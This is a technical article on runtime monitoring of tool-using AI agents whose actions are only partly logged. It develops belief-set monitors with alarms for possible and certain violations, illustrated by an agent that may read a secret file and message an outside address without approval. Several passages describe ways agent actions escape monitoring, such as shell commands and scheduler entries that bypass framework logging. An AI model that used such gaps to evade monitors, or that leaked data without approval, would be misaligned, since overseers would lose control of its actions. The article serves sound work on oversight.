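# Runtime verification of AI agents with belief sets: alarms for possible and certain violations

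## Monitoring an agent whose actions are only partly visible

Runtime verification checks a system against a stated rule while the system runs. A separate program, the monitor, reads a record of what the system does and gives a verdict after each entry. AI agents are hard to monitor this way because the record is rarely complete. An agent can change things without leaving an entry, and people and other programs can act on the same task through channels that the monitor does not read. A monitor can handle these gaps by keeping a belief set, which is the set of all conditions the system could be in, given the entries so far. It can then raise one alarm when a violation may have happened and another when a violation must have happened. These ideas come from fault diagnosis in engineering, from monitoring with temporal logic (a notation for statements about order in time) and from program refinement,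 the theory of how a detailed program relates to a simpler description of it.

### Checking an agent while it runs

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) describes the model as a reasoning engine that selects and orders tool calls, sub-tasks or robot actions. According to *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu et al., 2025), the usual design consists of the model, a framework that executes the tools, and a loop that manages the prompts and tool calls passing between them. For example, the model in a coding agent may issue a command to run tests. The framework runs them on the machine, and the loop returns the output to the model, which picks the next command.

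Model checking and testing are older ways to look for mistakes before a system goes into use. In model checking, engineers build a complete model of the system, and a program examines every execution the model allows. In testing, they run the system on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with what they expected. Runtime verification examines the execution that actually takes place, which is much easier than model checking. A model checker must establish that every possible execution of the system satisfies the rule, while a monitor only has to decide whether one sequence does. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) gives the difference for nondeterministic finite automata, a standard simple model of computation. Deciding whether one automaton accepts every sequence that another accepts is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial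 amount of memory. Deciding whether an automaton accepts a single given sequence takes only logarithmic memory on a nondeterministic machine. However, a monitor can detect a violation only in the run it watches.

Leucker and Schallhart remarked that systems of autonomous parties are next to impossible to analyse before execution. They were writing about software services, but the remark fits language-model agents better. Barke and Murali (2026) point out in *Agents as Software* that an agent's "program" is spread across prompts, tools, memories and plans, and that the agent may rewrite some of these during the run, so there may be no fixed object to check beforehand. They still recommend checking for problems such as ambiguous instructions before deployment, then monitoring the agent as it runs. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and judge runtime monitoring the most mature way to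 enforce safety rules on agents. They add that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task, and they give most of the field's main empirical claims their lowest rating for certainty.

### The running example and its vocabulary

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its files and e-mail. During a task, the agent might read a secret file, a human supervisor might approve disclosure, and the agent might send a message to someone outside the company. Once the agent has read the file, it must not send anything outside the company unless the supervisor has already approved disclosure.

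Barke and Murali list a similar rule that forbids external messages whose content derives from a confidential source. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use one that requires approval before any external export. The rule in the example depends on whether the agent has read the secret, not on whether the message contains it. This makes the rule easy to follow but somewhat stricter than a real policy needs to be.

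A state is everything about the system that matters to the rule at one moment. Here it consists of three yes-or-no facts: whether the agent has read the secret, whether the supervisor has approved, and whether the agent has already broken the rule. The last fact is necessary because approval that arrives after the message is sent does not undo the violation. A step takes the system from one state to the next, for example when the agent opens the file or sends the message. A trace is the sequence of steps so far.

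An observation is the part of a step that reaches the monitor. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define it exactly. Each step has a set σ of the elementary statements that are true at that step, and an observer *a* can see only the statements in some set AP<sub>a</sub>. The observation is σ ∩ AP<sub>a</sub>, the true statements that the observer can see. If the agent runs a script that opens the secret file, σ contains "script ran" and "secret read". A monitor that can see only "script ran" receives the same observation as it would from a harmless script.

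A safety rule forbids something, and every violation happens at a definite point and cannot be undone by what follows. The rule about the secret file is a safety rule, but "The agent eventually answers the customer" is not, because an answer may always still come. Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict, such as "violated" after the entry for an unapproved message. When some steps are hidden, the monitor must reach its verdict from the observations alone.

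### What the log leaves out

Agent frameworks record many details of tool calls. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for a tool call's arguments, its identifier and, if the call succeeded, its result. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents log fields for an "accept" or "reject" decision, the source of that decision (such as a configuration setting or the user) and the size of a tool's result in bytes. A monitor can learn from these logs which call the agent made and something about the result, but not necessarily what the call did to the machine.

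Shell commands are the clearest case. A shell command is a line of text that the operating system executes, and it can start any other program. Zheng and colleagues note that a single one is enough to escape logging inside the agent framework. The framework logs a successful "execute script" and the operating system records a process writing to a file, but neither record connects the two events. Their tool connects them by following every process the agent starts.

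Some effects escape even that. *AgentLoupe* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' effects through the operating system, describes an attack in which the agent adds an entry to the machine's scheduler. Agent-level logging captures the conversation and the new entry, but misses what happens later outside the agent framework, when the scheduler starts a shell that opens a network connection. Zheng and colleagues' tool also misses the shell and its connection, because it follows only the agent and its descendant processes.

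A log can also contain requests that were never carried out. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) distinguishes an attempt from its effect. When a gate rejects a request, the attempt still belongs in the log, even though the action did not happen. A monitor that treats every request as a completed action will report messages that were never sent.

Approvals go missing because they come from a person, often by some route other than a tool call. Kekatos and colleagues searched three published collections of agent runs, all made for research on safety and security, and found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 from R-Judge. None of the three has real timestamps. AgentDojo has no approvals because the user writes one message at the start and has no later turn in which to approve anything. We can therefore infer little from these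 figures about workplaces where a supervisor does answer.

A fourth collection, τ-bench, comes closer to that situation. Its instructions require the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything, and Kekatos and colleagues found that the user gave permission before the change in 1,039 of 1,980 runs (52.5%). But the user gives this permission in free text, and none of the 26 tools is an approval tool, so a monitor that reads only tool calls would miss all of these permissions.

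Ferrando measured the effect of such a gap in a small controlled test. The approvals took place inside the agent framework, while the agent's reports went out over the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. With events from both channels, the monitors handled all eight reporting requests correctly, blocking the six unsafe ones and releasing the two safe ones. When the monitor responsible for approvals received only the protocol's events, the system blocked both safe reports. When it received both channels without the labels that tied each event to its incident, an approval for one incident let through a report on another. The agent's own claims cannot fill the gap because, as Ferrando puts it, a model's statement that someone has approved an action is not evidence of approval.

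Other agents can also complicate monitoring. Zheng and colleagues watched six coding agents work on one project and found that they delayed one another over locked files. Barke and Murali describe sub-agents that modify a shared code repository in varying orders, which makes it hard to describe the repository in a way that stays true throughout. In the running example, a second agent might copy the secret into a shared notes file, and the first agent would then read the secret from a file with a harmless name.

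Delegation can make the log ambiguous. Suppose a parent agent acquires exclusive use of a resource and lends it to a sub-agent, under a rule that nobody may acquire a resource twice without a release in between. One log may place the parent's release before the sub-agent starts, while another may place it after the sub-agent finishes. Barke and Murali observe that one of these logs satisfies the rule and the other breaks it, though both describe the same run.

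### What may still happen and what may already have happened

Most work on runtime verification deals with uncertainty about the future. A monitor has to judge a run that has not ended, and the standard treatment is that of Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*. They take rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), whose usual meaning concerns infinite traces, and assign one of three verdicts to the finite trace so far:

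- false, if no continuation of the trace satisfies the rule;
- true, if every continuation satisfies it;
- inconclusive, in all other cases.

One of their examples requires that nothing bad happen before a program's initialisation. A counterpart for agents is "no external message until a human approves", written ¬send **U** approve, where **U** means "until". If a message goes out before approval, the verdict is false, and later approval does not change it. Once approval comes first, the verdict is true whatever the agent does next. Until either happens, the verdict is inconclusive. A monitor with only two verdicts would have to report the rule as satisfied or broken at that point, and either answer could mislead.

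Leucker and Schallhart set two requirements for such verdicts. Impartiality means that a monitor must not report true or false while some continuation could still lead to a different verdict. Anticipation means that it must report the verdict as soon as all continuations agree. The monitors of Bauer and colleagues meet both requirements, so they report a violation at the first entry that makes it inevitable.

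This treatment assumes that the monitor sees every step in full. Bollig lists complete observation among the standard assumptions of classical runtime verification. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) explicitly states this assumption in another form, in which the monitor treats anything absent from the trace as false. If the trace has no entry for an approval, the monitor treats the approval as not given. That inference is unsafe for an agent, as the missing approvals above show. It is also unsafe to conclude that the agent never read the secret because no entry mentions the file.

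Ferrando and Malvone work with a simulated rover that inspects barrels at a nuclear facility and cannot always report to the monitor whether a mark is a cut or a rust stain. They add verdicts to the usual three, including "undefined", which applies when no continuation of the run will let the monitor establish whether the rover satisfied or broke the rule. An operator can reasonably wait after an inconclusive verdict, but waiting will not resolve an undefined one.

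Fault diagnosis, the engineering study of how to infer hidden faults from visible behaviour, has dealt with the hidden past for longer. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) compares its diagnoser, a program that reports such faults, with the three-valued monitor of Bauer and colleagues. The diagnoser is uncertain when two traces produce the same observations but the property holds on only one of them. Learning which trace actually occurred would resolve this uncertainty, but not the monitor's inconclusive verdict, which arises when a fully visible trace has not yet satisfied or violated the property.

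Bollig's notes treat both kinds of uncertainty together. The monitor outputs true if the rule holds on every execution that fits the observations, false if the rule fails on every one, and "?" otherwise. The "?" may mean that the agent has not yet acted, or that it acted out of sight. These two cases are worth distinguishing because they are very different for someone deciding whether to stop the agent.

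To reason about a hidden past, the monitor also needs a model of the system: its possible states, the steps between them, and what can be observed at each step. Classical runtime verification can treat the system as a black box, but Bozzano and colleagues point out that diagnosis cannot, since inferring an unseen event requires some knowledge of how the system behaves. With a model, the monitor can consider every history that could lie behind a gap. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) does something similar for event streams with missing stretches, representing each gap by the set of all traces that could have occurred in it.

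In the example of the agent with the secret file, the log might have only two entries, showing that the agent ran a script that searched a project folder and then sent a message to an outside address. The secret file is in that folder, but the script may or may not have opened it. The supervisor gives approvals in a chat application that the monitor does not read. Four histories fit this log, because the agent may or may not have read the secret and the supervisor may or may not have approved. The message is a violation in only one of them, where the agent read the secret and had no approval. Later events cannot change whether the message was a violation, because it has already been sent.

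A monitor can raise the alarm when a violation may have happened, or only when one must have. The first kind of alarm needs only one of the four histories to contain a violation, so it goes off here, but it will also go off on every ordinary day when the agent searches that folder and writes to a customer. The second kind needs all four to contain a violation, so it stays silent even on the day the secret leaks.

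## How the belief set is updated and when each alarm is raised

In the example of the secret file, four histories fitted a log of two entries. The monitor only needs to keep the states in which such histories end. The current state determines what the system can do next and shows whether the agent has already broken the rule, so two histories that end in the same state need only one place in the set. The belief set therefore never has more members than the model has states. A list of full histories could grow much larger, because each uncertain entry can multiply it and a long task may produce thousands of entries.

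### The update rule

The belief set initially contains every state in which the system might begin. When an entry arrives, the monitor follows every step in the model that could have produced that entry from a state in the set. The states these steps lead to form the new set. A state with no step that fits the entry contributes nothing, so the set can shrink.

Some steps, such as the supervisor's approvals in the chat application, leave no entry. The monitor has to allow for any number of unseen steps before each entry. Let reach(B) be the set of all states that the system can get to from a state in B by zero or more unseen steps. The usual name for this is the unobservable reach, which *Joint State Estimation Under Attack of Discrete Event Systems* (2019) defines for a single starting state. If B<sub>k−1</sub> is the belief set after k−1 entries and o<sub>k</sub> is the next entry, the update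 is

B<sub>k</sub> = { q′ : some state q in reach(B<sub>k−1</sub>) has a step to q′ that shows o<sub>k</sub> },

and B<sub>0</sub> is the set of possible initial states.

The update combines a prediction with a correction. *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) separates the two because its monitor switches its sensors off between readings. While the sensors are off, the monitor predicts by replacing the belief set with all successors of its members. When a reading arrives, the monitor corrects the set by keeping only the members that agree with the reading. *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, 2019) performs both operations at every entry. Its observations are conditions on the state, so an entry can establish one fact about the state and leave another unknown.

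The formula above describes the system at the moment of the latest entry. The observer in *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) also includes the states that the system may have reached since then through unseen events. If the system can break a rule without leaving an entry, a monitor that waits for the next entry before accounting for unseen events will report the violation late. In the running example, every message to the outside leaves an entry, so the formula above is enough.

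### The conditions for each alarm

After each update the monitor compares the belief set with Unsafe, the set of all unsafe states in the model:

- It raises the possible-violation alarm if B<sub>k</sub> ∩ Unsafe ≠ ∅, which means that at least one state in the belief set is unsafe.
- It raises the certain-violation alarm if B<sub>k</sub> ≠ ∅ and B<sub>k</sub> ⊆ Unsafe, which means that the belief set has members and all of them are unsafe.
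- It reports an empty belief set if B<sub>k</sub> = ∅.

The certain-violation alarm needs the condition B<sub>k</sub> ≠ ∅ because, in logic, any statement about every member of an empty set counts as true, so an empty set would otherwise set off the alarm. An empty set means that no run of the model fits the log, so the model or a record must be wrong. It is not evidence that the agent did anything wrong. Updating an empty set gives another empty set, so someone has to correct the mistake and restart the monitor.

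Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta call this verdict "out-of-model" and use it alongside "satisfied", "violated" and "unknown". Their monitor keeps one set of states for runs that satisfy the rule and another for runs that violate it. If both sets are empty, the verdict is "out-of-model". If only the satisfying set is empty, the verdict is "violated", and if only the violating set is empty, it is "satisfied". Otherwise it is "unknown".

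The monitor's rules can concern the future, so "unknown" may only mean that the run is not over. However, a reset signal makes the monitor evaluate the rule anew from the current entry while keeping what it has inferred about the past. With a reset at every entry, it can check rules that concern only the past. For the rule "there has been no violation so far", "unknown" then means that the belief set contains both safe and unsafe states. The possible-violation alarm corresponds to "unknown" or "violated", and the certain-violation alarm corresponds only to "violated".

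### Four entries in the running example

Each state is a triple (r, a, v), where r is 1 if the agent has read the secret, a is 1 if the supervisor has approved disclosure, and v is 1 if the agent has broken the rule. The unsafe states are those with v = 1. Approval may arrive unseen before any entry, and the supervisor never revokes it. A message to the outside changes v to 1 if r = 1 and a = 0, and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. The system starts at (0,0,0).

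| Entry | Belief set after the entry | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0,0,0) | None |
| 1. Shell command that may have read the secret | (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0) | None |
| 2. Message to an outside address | (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,1), (1,1,0) | Possible violation |
| 3. Vault log confirming that the command read the secret | (1,0,1), (1,1,1), (1,1,0) | Possible violation |
| 4. Register showing no approval | (1,0,1) | Certain violation |

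The uncertain read and the unseen approval again give four possibilities, all with v = 0 because the agent has not sent anything.

The message changes only (1,0,0), which becomes (1,0,1). Approval could also have arrived just before the message, but that leads only to states already in the set. One state is now unsafe, so the monitor raises the possible-violation alarm.

The third entry comes from the vault, the service that stores the secret and keeps its own log. It removes the two states with r = 0. Meanwhile, the supervisor may have approved the disclosure too late, which adds (1,1,1). In (1,1,0), the approval came before the message. The vault's entry concerns an earlier moment, but the monitor can treat it as a condition on the current state because nothing after the shell command could have read the secret. If a later command could have read it, the state would need another variable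 to record whether the shell command did.

Finally, the register of approvals shows no approval. Only (1,0,1) now fits, so the monitor raises the certain-violation alarm, with a detection delay of two steps from the message. The possible-violation alarm had no delay.

The last inference depends on the supervisor never revoking an approval. If the supervisor could revoke one without the monitor seeing it, (1,1,0) could turn into (1,0,0), and the register would leave both (1,0,0) and (1,0,1) in the belief set. The possible-violation alarm would stay on. But the monitor could not raise the certain-violation alarm, because the agent might have had approval when it sent the message.

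### Why the state records past violations

If the state consisted only of r and a, the set would contain only (1,0) after the fourth entry. An agent that had read the secret and sent nothing would be in the same state, so the set would not show whether a violation had occurred.

*Selective Monitoring* (2018) handles this for rules in general by making each member of a belief a pair, consisting of a system state and the state of a small automaton that tracks progress on the rule. In the running example, v serves as that automaton. Wang and colleagues similarly pair the physical state of a drone or spacecraft with its list of remaining sub-tasks.

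Since v never returns to 0, the certain-violation alarm stays on once raised, unless the belief set becomes empty. Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, prove more generally that further observations can change a verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" only to "out-of-model". The monitor can withdraw the possible-violation alarm. If the vault's log had shown that the shell command did not read the secret, the third entry would have left (0,0,0) and (0,1,0). Both are safe, so the monitor would have withdrawn the alarm.

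A "possible" violation is one that may already have happened. After the first entry, the set contains (1,0,0), a state from which a single message would break the rule. The monitor raises no alarm, because the agent may still wait for approval or send nothing. If the monitor raised an alarm for every state from which the agent could break a rule, the alarm would be on during much of the agent's ordinary work.

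Some monitors look ahead. Wang and colleagues call a belief safe only if the system can still complete its task from every member, so a drone can count as unsafe once it is too far away to meet a deadline, even if the deadline hasn't passed. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta describe a factory where a belt carries bottles past three positions, and every bottle must contain two ingredients by the last. In one run, a hidden fault at state 4 prevented the machine from filling a bottle. A monitor with a model of the factory reported a violation at state 6, before the bottle had broken the rule, because nothing further along the belt would fill it. A monitor without the model could report the violation only at state 10, when the bottle had reached the last position.

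The same belief set can support such a forecast if an engineer adds to Unsafe the states from which a violation is unavoidable. The update rule stays the same. But an alarm may then predict harm rather than report it, and whoever receives it needs to know which.

### Why the alarms are reliable

Both guarantees hold because the actual state is always in the belief set, which requires three assumptions. The list of initial states must include the real one, the model must contain every step the system takes, and each log entry must match the entry the model assigns to that step. The last assumption rules out lost, forged or misplaced entries.

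The proof is by induction on the number of entries. At the start, the actual state is in B<sub>0</sub> by assumption. Suppose the actual state is in B<sub>k−1</sub> after k−1 entries. Before the next entry the system takes zero or more unseen steps, which bring it to a state in reach(B<sub>k−1</sub>). It then takes a step that shows o<sub>k</sub> and arrives in a state s<sub>k</sub>. The model contains this step, so the update rule includes s<sub>k</sub> in B<sub>k</sub>.

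Under the three assumptions, the belief set always contains s<sub>k</sub>. If the agent has broken the rule, s<sub>k</sub> is unsafe, so the set contains an unsafe state and the possible-violation alarm is on. This alarm therefore never misses a violation. If the certain-violation alarm is on, every state in the set is unsafe, including s<sub>k</sub>, so the agent has broken the rule. This alarm is therefore never false. An empty set does not contain s<sub>k</sub>, so it shows that at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

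The certain-violation alarm is "sound" in the sense of *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (2022), where a sound monitor gives only correct verdicts. Other papers use the word almost the opposite way, which would make the possible-violation alarm the sound one. In *Applying Formal Methods to Networking* (2013), a sound debugger misses no error of a given class. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) describes a sound analysis as one that considers more executions than the program may really have, and so may give spurious warnings.

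The two uses are consistent if soundness means making no false claims. A program analyser is used to show that a program has no errors, so it is sound if it never passes a program that has one. The certain-violation alarm signals that a violation has occurred, so it is sound if it is raised only when that is true.

### Why no monitor can do better with the same information

A monitor could include the actual state by keeping every state in the model, so the guarantees alone do not show that the belief set is as small as it could be. To show that, we also need to prove the converse, that every state in B<sub>k</sub> is the end of some history that the model allows and that would have produced the same log.

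Induction proves this too. Each initial state is the end of a history with no steps. Any state in B<sub>k</sub> is reached from a state in B<sub>k−1</sub> by some unseen steps and one step that shows o<sub>k</sub>. Adding these steps to a history that ends in the earlier state and produces the log up to o<sub>k−1</sub> gives a history that ends in the later state and produces the log up to o<sub>k</sub>.

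Any other monitor that has the same model and log and never misses a violation must raise an alarm whenever the possible-violation alarm is on. When that alarm is on, the belief set contains an unsafe state, so the agent breaks the rule in at least one history that produces the log. The other monitor must give the same verdict on every history that produces this log, because it cannot distinguish them. If it raised no alarm, it would therefore miss the violation in that history.

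Suppose instead that the other monitor reports a violation while the certain-violation alarm is off. The belief set then contains a safe state, so the agent obeys the rule in at least one history that produces this log. In that history, the other monitor's report would be a false alarm. So no monitor that avoids false alarms can report a violation before the certain-violation alarm does. Bollig uses the same kind of argument, with two histories that produce the same observations, to show when a fault diagnoser can exist.

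This result has two limits. First, a monitor with a more accurate model or an additional log may do better. Second, silence at any entry where the actual state is unsafe counts as a miss. A monitor that may wait before it reports could raise fewer alarms. In the running example, it could wait for the vault's log and stay silent on days when the shell command turns out to have been harmless, but on the day of a real leak its alarm would come later.

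### Bollig's knowledge monitor

Bollig gives the construction for any statement in linear temporal logic, including statements about the past. After each entry, the resulting "knowledge monitor" accepts the log if the statement holds on every model run consistent with the log.

The construction first combines the model with the statement into an automaton, in which each state is marked 1 if the statement is true at that point and 0 if it is false. In the running example, v is this mark for the statement "the agent has broken the rule". The construction then removes every state from which no complete run of the model can continue. No real run passes through such a state, and leaving it in the belief set could prevent the monitor from reaching a conclusion.

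The last stage is the subset construction, the standard way to turn a nondeterministic automaton into a deterministic one. Each state B of the new automaton is a set of states of the old one. If the monitor receives observation σ, it moves from B to

δ(B, σ) = { q′ : some q in B has a step τ to q′ with obs(τ) = σ },

where obs(τ) is the visible part of the step. The monitor accepts when every state in its current set has the mark 1.

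The correctness proof uses an invariant, a condition that remains true after every update. After a log u, the monitor's set contains exactly the states q for which some finite run shows u and ends in q. Bollig proves both directions by induction, corresponding to the two inductions above. If every state in the set has the mark 1, the statement holds on every run that fits the log, since each of those runs passes through a state in the set. If some state in the set has the mark 0, at least one complete run passes through it after showing u, because the construction has removed the dead ends. The statement is false on that run, so the monitor correctly does not accept.

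Bollig's basic version assumes that every step produces an observation, even if it is empty, so the observer can count steps. In one example, a normal step shows p and a step with an error shows nothing, so the observer can recognise the error from the empty observation. The approvals in the running example leave no entry in the log at all. They need the asynchronous version, in which the log omits steps with empty observations. Bollig notes that the definitions and constructions extend to this version.

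Two knowledge monitors together provide both alarms. A monitor for "the agent has broken the rule" accepts when the certain-violation alarm is on. A monitor for "the agent has not broken the rule" accepts when every state in the belief set is safe, so the possible-violation alarm is on whenever this monitor does not accept. Bollig sets a similar exercise, which combines a monitor for "an error has occurred" with one for "no error had occurred up to D steps ago" to give a three-valued diagnosis.

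If the belief set is empty, both knowledge monitors accept, although their statements contradict each other. The correctness proof still holds because it covers only logs that the model can produce. A monitor that runs on real logs should therefore check for an empty set first.

### The cost of keeping the set

A model with n states has 2<sup>n</sup> sets of states, so the deterministic automaton can be enormous. The running example has three yes-or-no facts, which give eight states and 256 possible sets. Twenty facts give about a million states, and the number of possible sets has more than 300,000 digits.

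A monitor can avoid building this automaton in advance because it uses only the current set. According to *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, building the whole observer takes time that grows exponentially with the number of states, while each update of the current set takes polynomial time. In the four-entry run, the monitor computed only four new sets.

Even one set can be too long to list if the model has millions of states. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta store sets as logical formulas in binary decision diagrams, which are compact graphs for such formulas. The set after the second entry in the example is

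v ↔ (r ∧ ¬a),

meaning that the agent has broken the rule exactly if it has read the secret and has no approval. After the third entry the set is r ∧ (a ∨ v). If the state also contained twenty unrelated facts about which the monitor had no information, a list of the set's members would be about a million times longer, but the formulas would stay the same. The time per entry in their method depends on the sizes of the model and the rule and not on the length of the log, and the memory it needs is bounded. Formulas can also become very large, so the saving depends on the system.

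*On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) combines both techniques in a related task, constructing a controller that satisfies a rule when it cannot observe every variable. The method generates belief sets only as the search reaches them and represents each by a formula. According to the paper, an earlier implementation of belief states added another exponential increase in complexity, making the worst case triply exponential.

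### Sets that are too large or too small

A monitor often cannot keep the exact belief set, because computing it requires too much computation or the model is only approximate. It can instead keep a larger set that contains the exact one. The actual state is still in this larger set, so the possible-violation alarm still misses no violations and the certain-violation alarm is still never false.

An extra unsafe state can set off the possible-violation alarm when the log already rules out a violation, and an extra safe state can delay or prevent the certain-violation alarm. Extra states can also hide a mistake in the model by keeping the belief set from becoming empty.

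Monitors often keep extra states because they store the possible values of each variable separately. After the second entry in the example, r, a and v can each be 0 or 1. A monitor that stores only these three ranges has to allow all eight combinations, although the exact set has four members. The third entry removes the combinations with r = 0 and the fourth removes those with a = 1, which leaves (1,0,0) and (1,0,1). Since (1,0,0) is safe, the monitor cannot raise the certain-violation alarm, even though the exact set contains only (1,0,1).

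The same monitor also raises more false alarms. If the vault's log shows that the command did not read the secret, the exact set contains only safe states. The larger set still contains (0,0,1) and (0,1,1), in which the agent leaked a secret it never read, so the possible-violation alarm stays on. A coupling invariant, such as "v is 1 only if r is 1", would exclude both states.

Monitors for numerical data have the same problem when they use intervals. Leucker and colleagues use an interval to represent an unknown number in an event stream. They prove that this is sound, and that each of their basic operations is as accurate as applying the original operation to each possible value. The accuracy of the final verdict still depends on the rule and the input. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) criticises an interval-based monitoring method for giving overly pessimistic verdicts when sensor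 readings are uncertain.

Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues prove that admitting more behaviours or more possible observations can never make a verdict more specific. In one of their examples, event *a* must occur within the first 10 time units and event *b* must not occur within the first 20. The monitor cannot see *b*. It sees *a* at time 0, again between times 6 and 7, and again between times 15 and 16. If *b* can occur at any time, the monitor can never conclude that the run satisfies the rule. If the model excludes *b* from the first time unit and from the 10 units after each *a*, the monitor can report "satisfied" at time 16. That verdict can be trusted only if *b* really cannot occur at those times.

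A belief set that omits real possibilities loses both guarantees. Suppose the model assumes that the shell command never reads the secret. After the command, the set contains only (0,0,0) and (0,1,0), and the message adds no unsafe state. If the command did read the secret and the supervisor had not approved, the possible-violation alarm misses the leak. Only the vault's later log entry reveals the mistake in this run, because it matches no state and leaves the set empty.

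The certain-violation alarm can fail in a similar way. If the model leaves out approvals given in the chat application, the set after the message contains (0,0,0) and (1,0,1). The vault's entry leaves only (1,0,1), so the monitor reports a certain violation at the third entry. But the supervisor may have approved the message in the chat before the agent sent it.

If engineers are unsure whether a system can take some step, it is therefore safer to include the step in the model. This matters especially for AI agents, because a hand-written model may not cover everything their scripts can do. But a model with very many doubtful steps may keep the possible-violation alarm on almost constantly and prevent the certain-violation alarm from ever being raised. A monitor that runs short of memory can likewise keep both guarantees by replacing its set with a coarser description, such as intervals,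 that still covers every member. If it instead discards the states that seem least likely, it may discard the actual one.

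## How coupling invariants narrow the belief set

A coupling invariant relates variables in a way that rules out some combinations of their values. For example, "the agent has broken the rule only if it has read the secret" rules out states where v is true and r is false. The most useful coupling invariants relate a hidden variable to something the monitor can observe. If every approved message carries an approval number, the monitor can infer the supervisor's hidden decision from the message.

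### From program refinement to monitoring

In program refinement, engineers start with a simple description of a system and replace it step by step with more detailed ones until they have a working program. The simple and detailed descriptions usually have different variables, so engineers need a condition that links the abstract states to the concrete ones. This condition is called the gluing invariant in Event-B, a method for developing systems this way, and a coupling invariant in other writing on refinement.

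Bert, Potet and Stouls (2010), in *GeneSyst*, set out what the engineers have to prove. Let I be the invariant of the abstract description and J the condition that links the two descriptions. For every event e with an abstract version e<sup>S</sup> and a detailed version e<sup>R</sup>, they must show that

I ∧ J ⇒ [e<sup>R</sup>]⟨e<sup>S</sup>⟩J.

If the two descriptions are in linked states, then for every possible outcome of the detailed event, the abstract event must have a possible outcome that links them again. A similar condition covers the initial states. An event that exists only in the detailed description must preserve the link while the abstract state stays the same.

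A monitor uses the link in the opposite direction from a developer, starting with the detailed event and working out what it means for the rule. Stouls and Potet (2010), in *Security Policy Enforcement Through Refinement Process*, modelled such a monitor for a network. Their security policy specifies which people may use which services, but the monitor receives only messages between machines and ports. Configuration files link the two by listing the users of each machine and the service behind each port.

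In Stouls and Potet's example, James and Alice share a computer. Both may use the mail service, but only James may use the intranet. A message from their computer to the mail port gets the status "Pass" because the policy permits it whoever sent it. A message to the intranet port gets "Conflict" because the policy permits it if James sent it and forbids it if Alice did. The third status, "Fail", means that the policy forbids every action that could have produced the message. The possible-violation alarm corresponds to "Conflict" or "Fail", and the certain-violation alarm to "Fail" alone. However, the monitor checks each message without regard to earlier ones, so it does not carry a belief set from one entry to the next.

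### Applying an invariant to the belief set

Let Inv be the set of all states that satisfy the invariant. If U<sub>k</sub> is the set that the update rule gives after entry k, the monitor keeps only the states that are also in Inv:

B<sub>k</sub> = U<sub>k</sub> ∩ Inv.

The next update starts from this smaller set, so the invariant can also narrow later sets. If the monitor stores the set as a logical formula, it only has to join the invariant to the formula with "and". An invariant that holds at every moment also restricts the unseen steps between entries. A monitor that applies it only after each entry may keep some extra states, but both guarantees still hold.

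The guarantees now also assume that the invariant is true of the real system. If it is, the actual state is always in Inv, so intersecting the belief set with Inv never removes that state, and the earlier proofs still hold.

An invariant that the model already implies removes nothing from an exact belief set. Every member of the set is the end of some history that the model allows, so it already satisfies the invariant. For example, the model implies "v is 1 only if r is 1", because v can change to 1 only when r is 1, and r never returns to 0.

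The same invariant is useful when the stored set is only approximate. After the message in the running example, a monitor that stores r, a and v separately has to allow eight combinations. The invariant removes (0,0,1) and (0,1,1), which leaves six, while the exact set has four. The two extra states are (1,0,0), which the message would have turned into (1,0,1), and (1,1,1), which requires an approval after the violation. The condition v ↔ (r ∧ ¬a) describes the exact set at this entry and would remove both states, but it is not an invariant because a late approval can make it false.

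With these six states, the monitor can withdraw the possible-violation alarm if the vault's log shows that the command did not read the secret. The invariant does not help the monitor raise the certain-violation alarm, because it does not exclude the safe state (1,0,0), which prevents that alarm.

The invariant also helps a monitor that starts in the middle of a run. Without information about the earlier steps, the monitor has to begin with all eight combinations. The invariant reduces these to the six states that the system can reach from (0,0,0). If the first entry then shows that nobody has opened the secret file, the monitor can conclude that the agent has not broken the rule so far.

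To shrink an exact belief set, an invariant has to contain knowledge that the model lacks.

### Two invariants in the running example

Suppose the company's mail system puts an approval number on every approved message and on no other, and that the message in the running example has no number. Alternatively, suppose the vault opens only to an agent that already holds approval, so that r is 1 only if a is 1. The four log entries then produce these belief sets:

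| Entry | With approval numbers | With the vault rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shell command that may have read the secret | (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0), (1,1,0): no alarm | (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,1,0): no alarm |
| 2. Message to an outside address, without a number | (0,0,0), (1,0,1): possible violation | (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,1,0): no alarm |
| 3. Vault log confirming the read | (1,0,1), (1,1,1): certain violation | (1,1,0): no alarm |
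| 4. Register showing no approval | (1,0,1): certain violation | Empty set |

Because the message has no number, the agent must have sent it without approval, which rules out (0,1,0) and (1,1,0). The possible-violation alarm stays on because the agent may have read the secret. When the vault's log confirms the read, both remaining states are unsafe, so the certain-violation alarm comes at the third entry instead of the fourth. One of these states is (1,1,1), in which the supervisor approved only after the message was sent, so it is still unsafe. If the message had carried a number, the set would have contained only (0,1,0) and (1,1,0), and neither alarm would have been raised.

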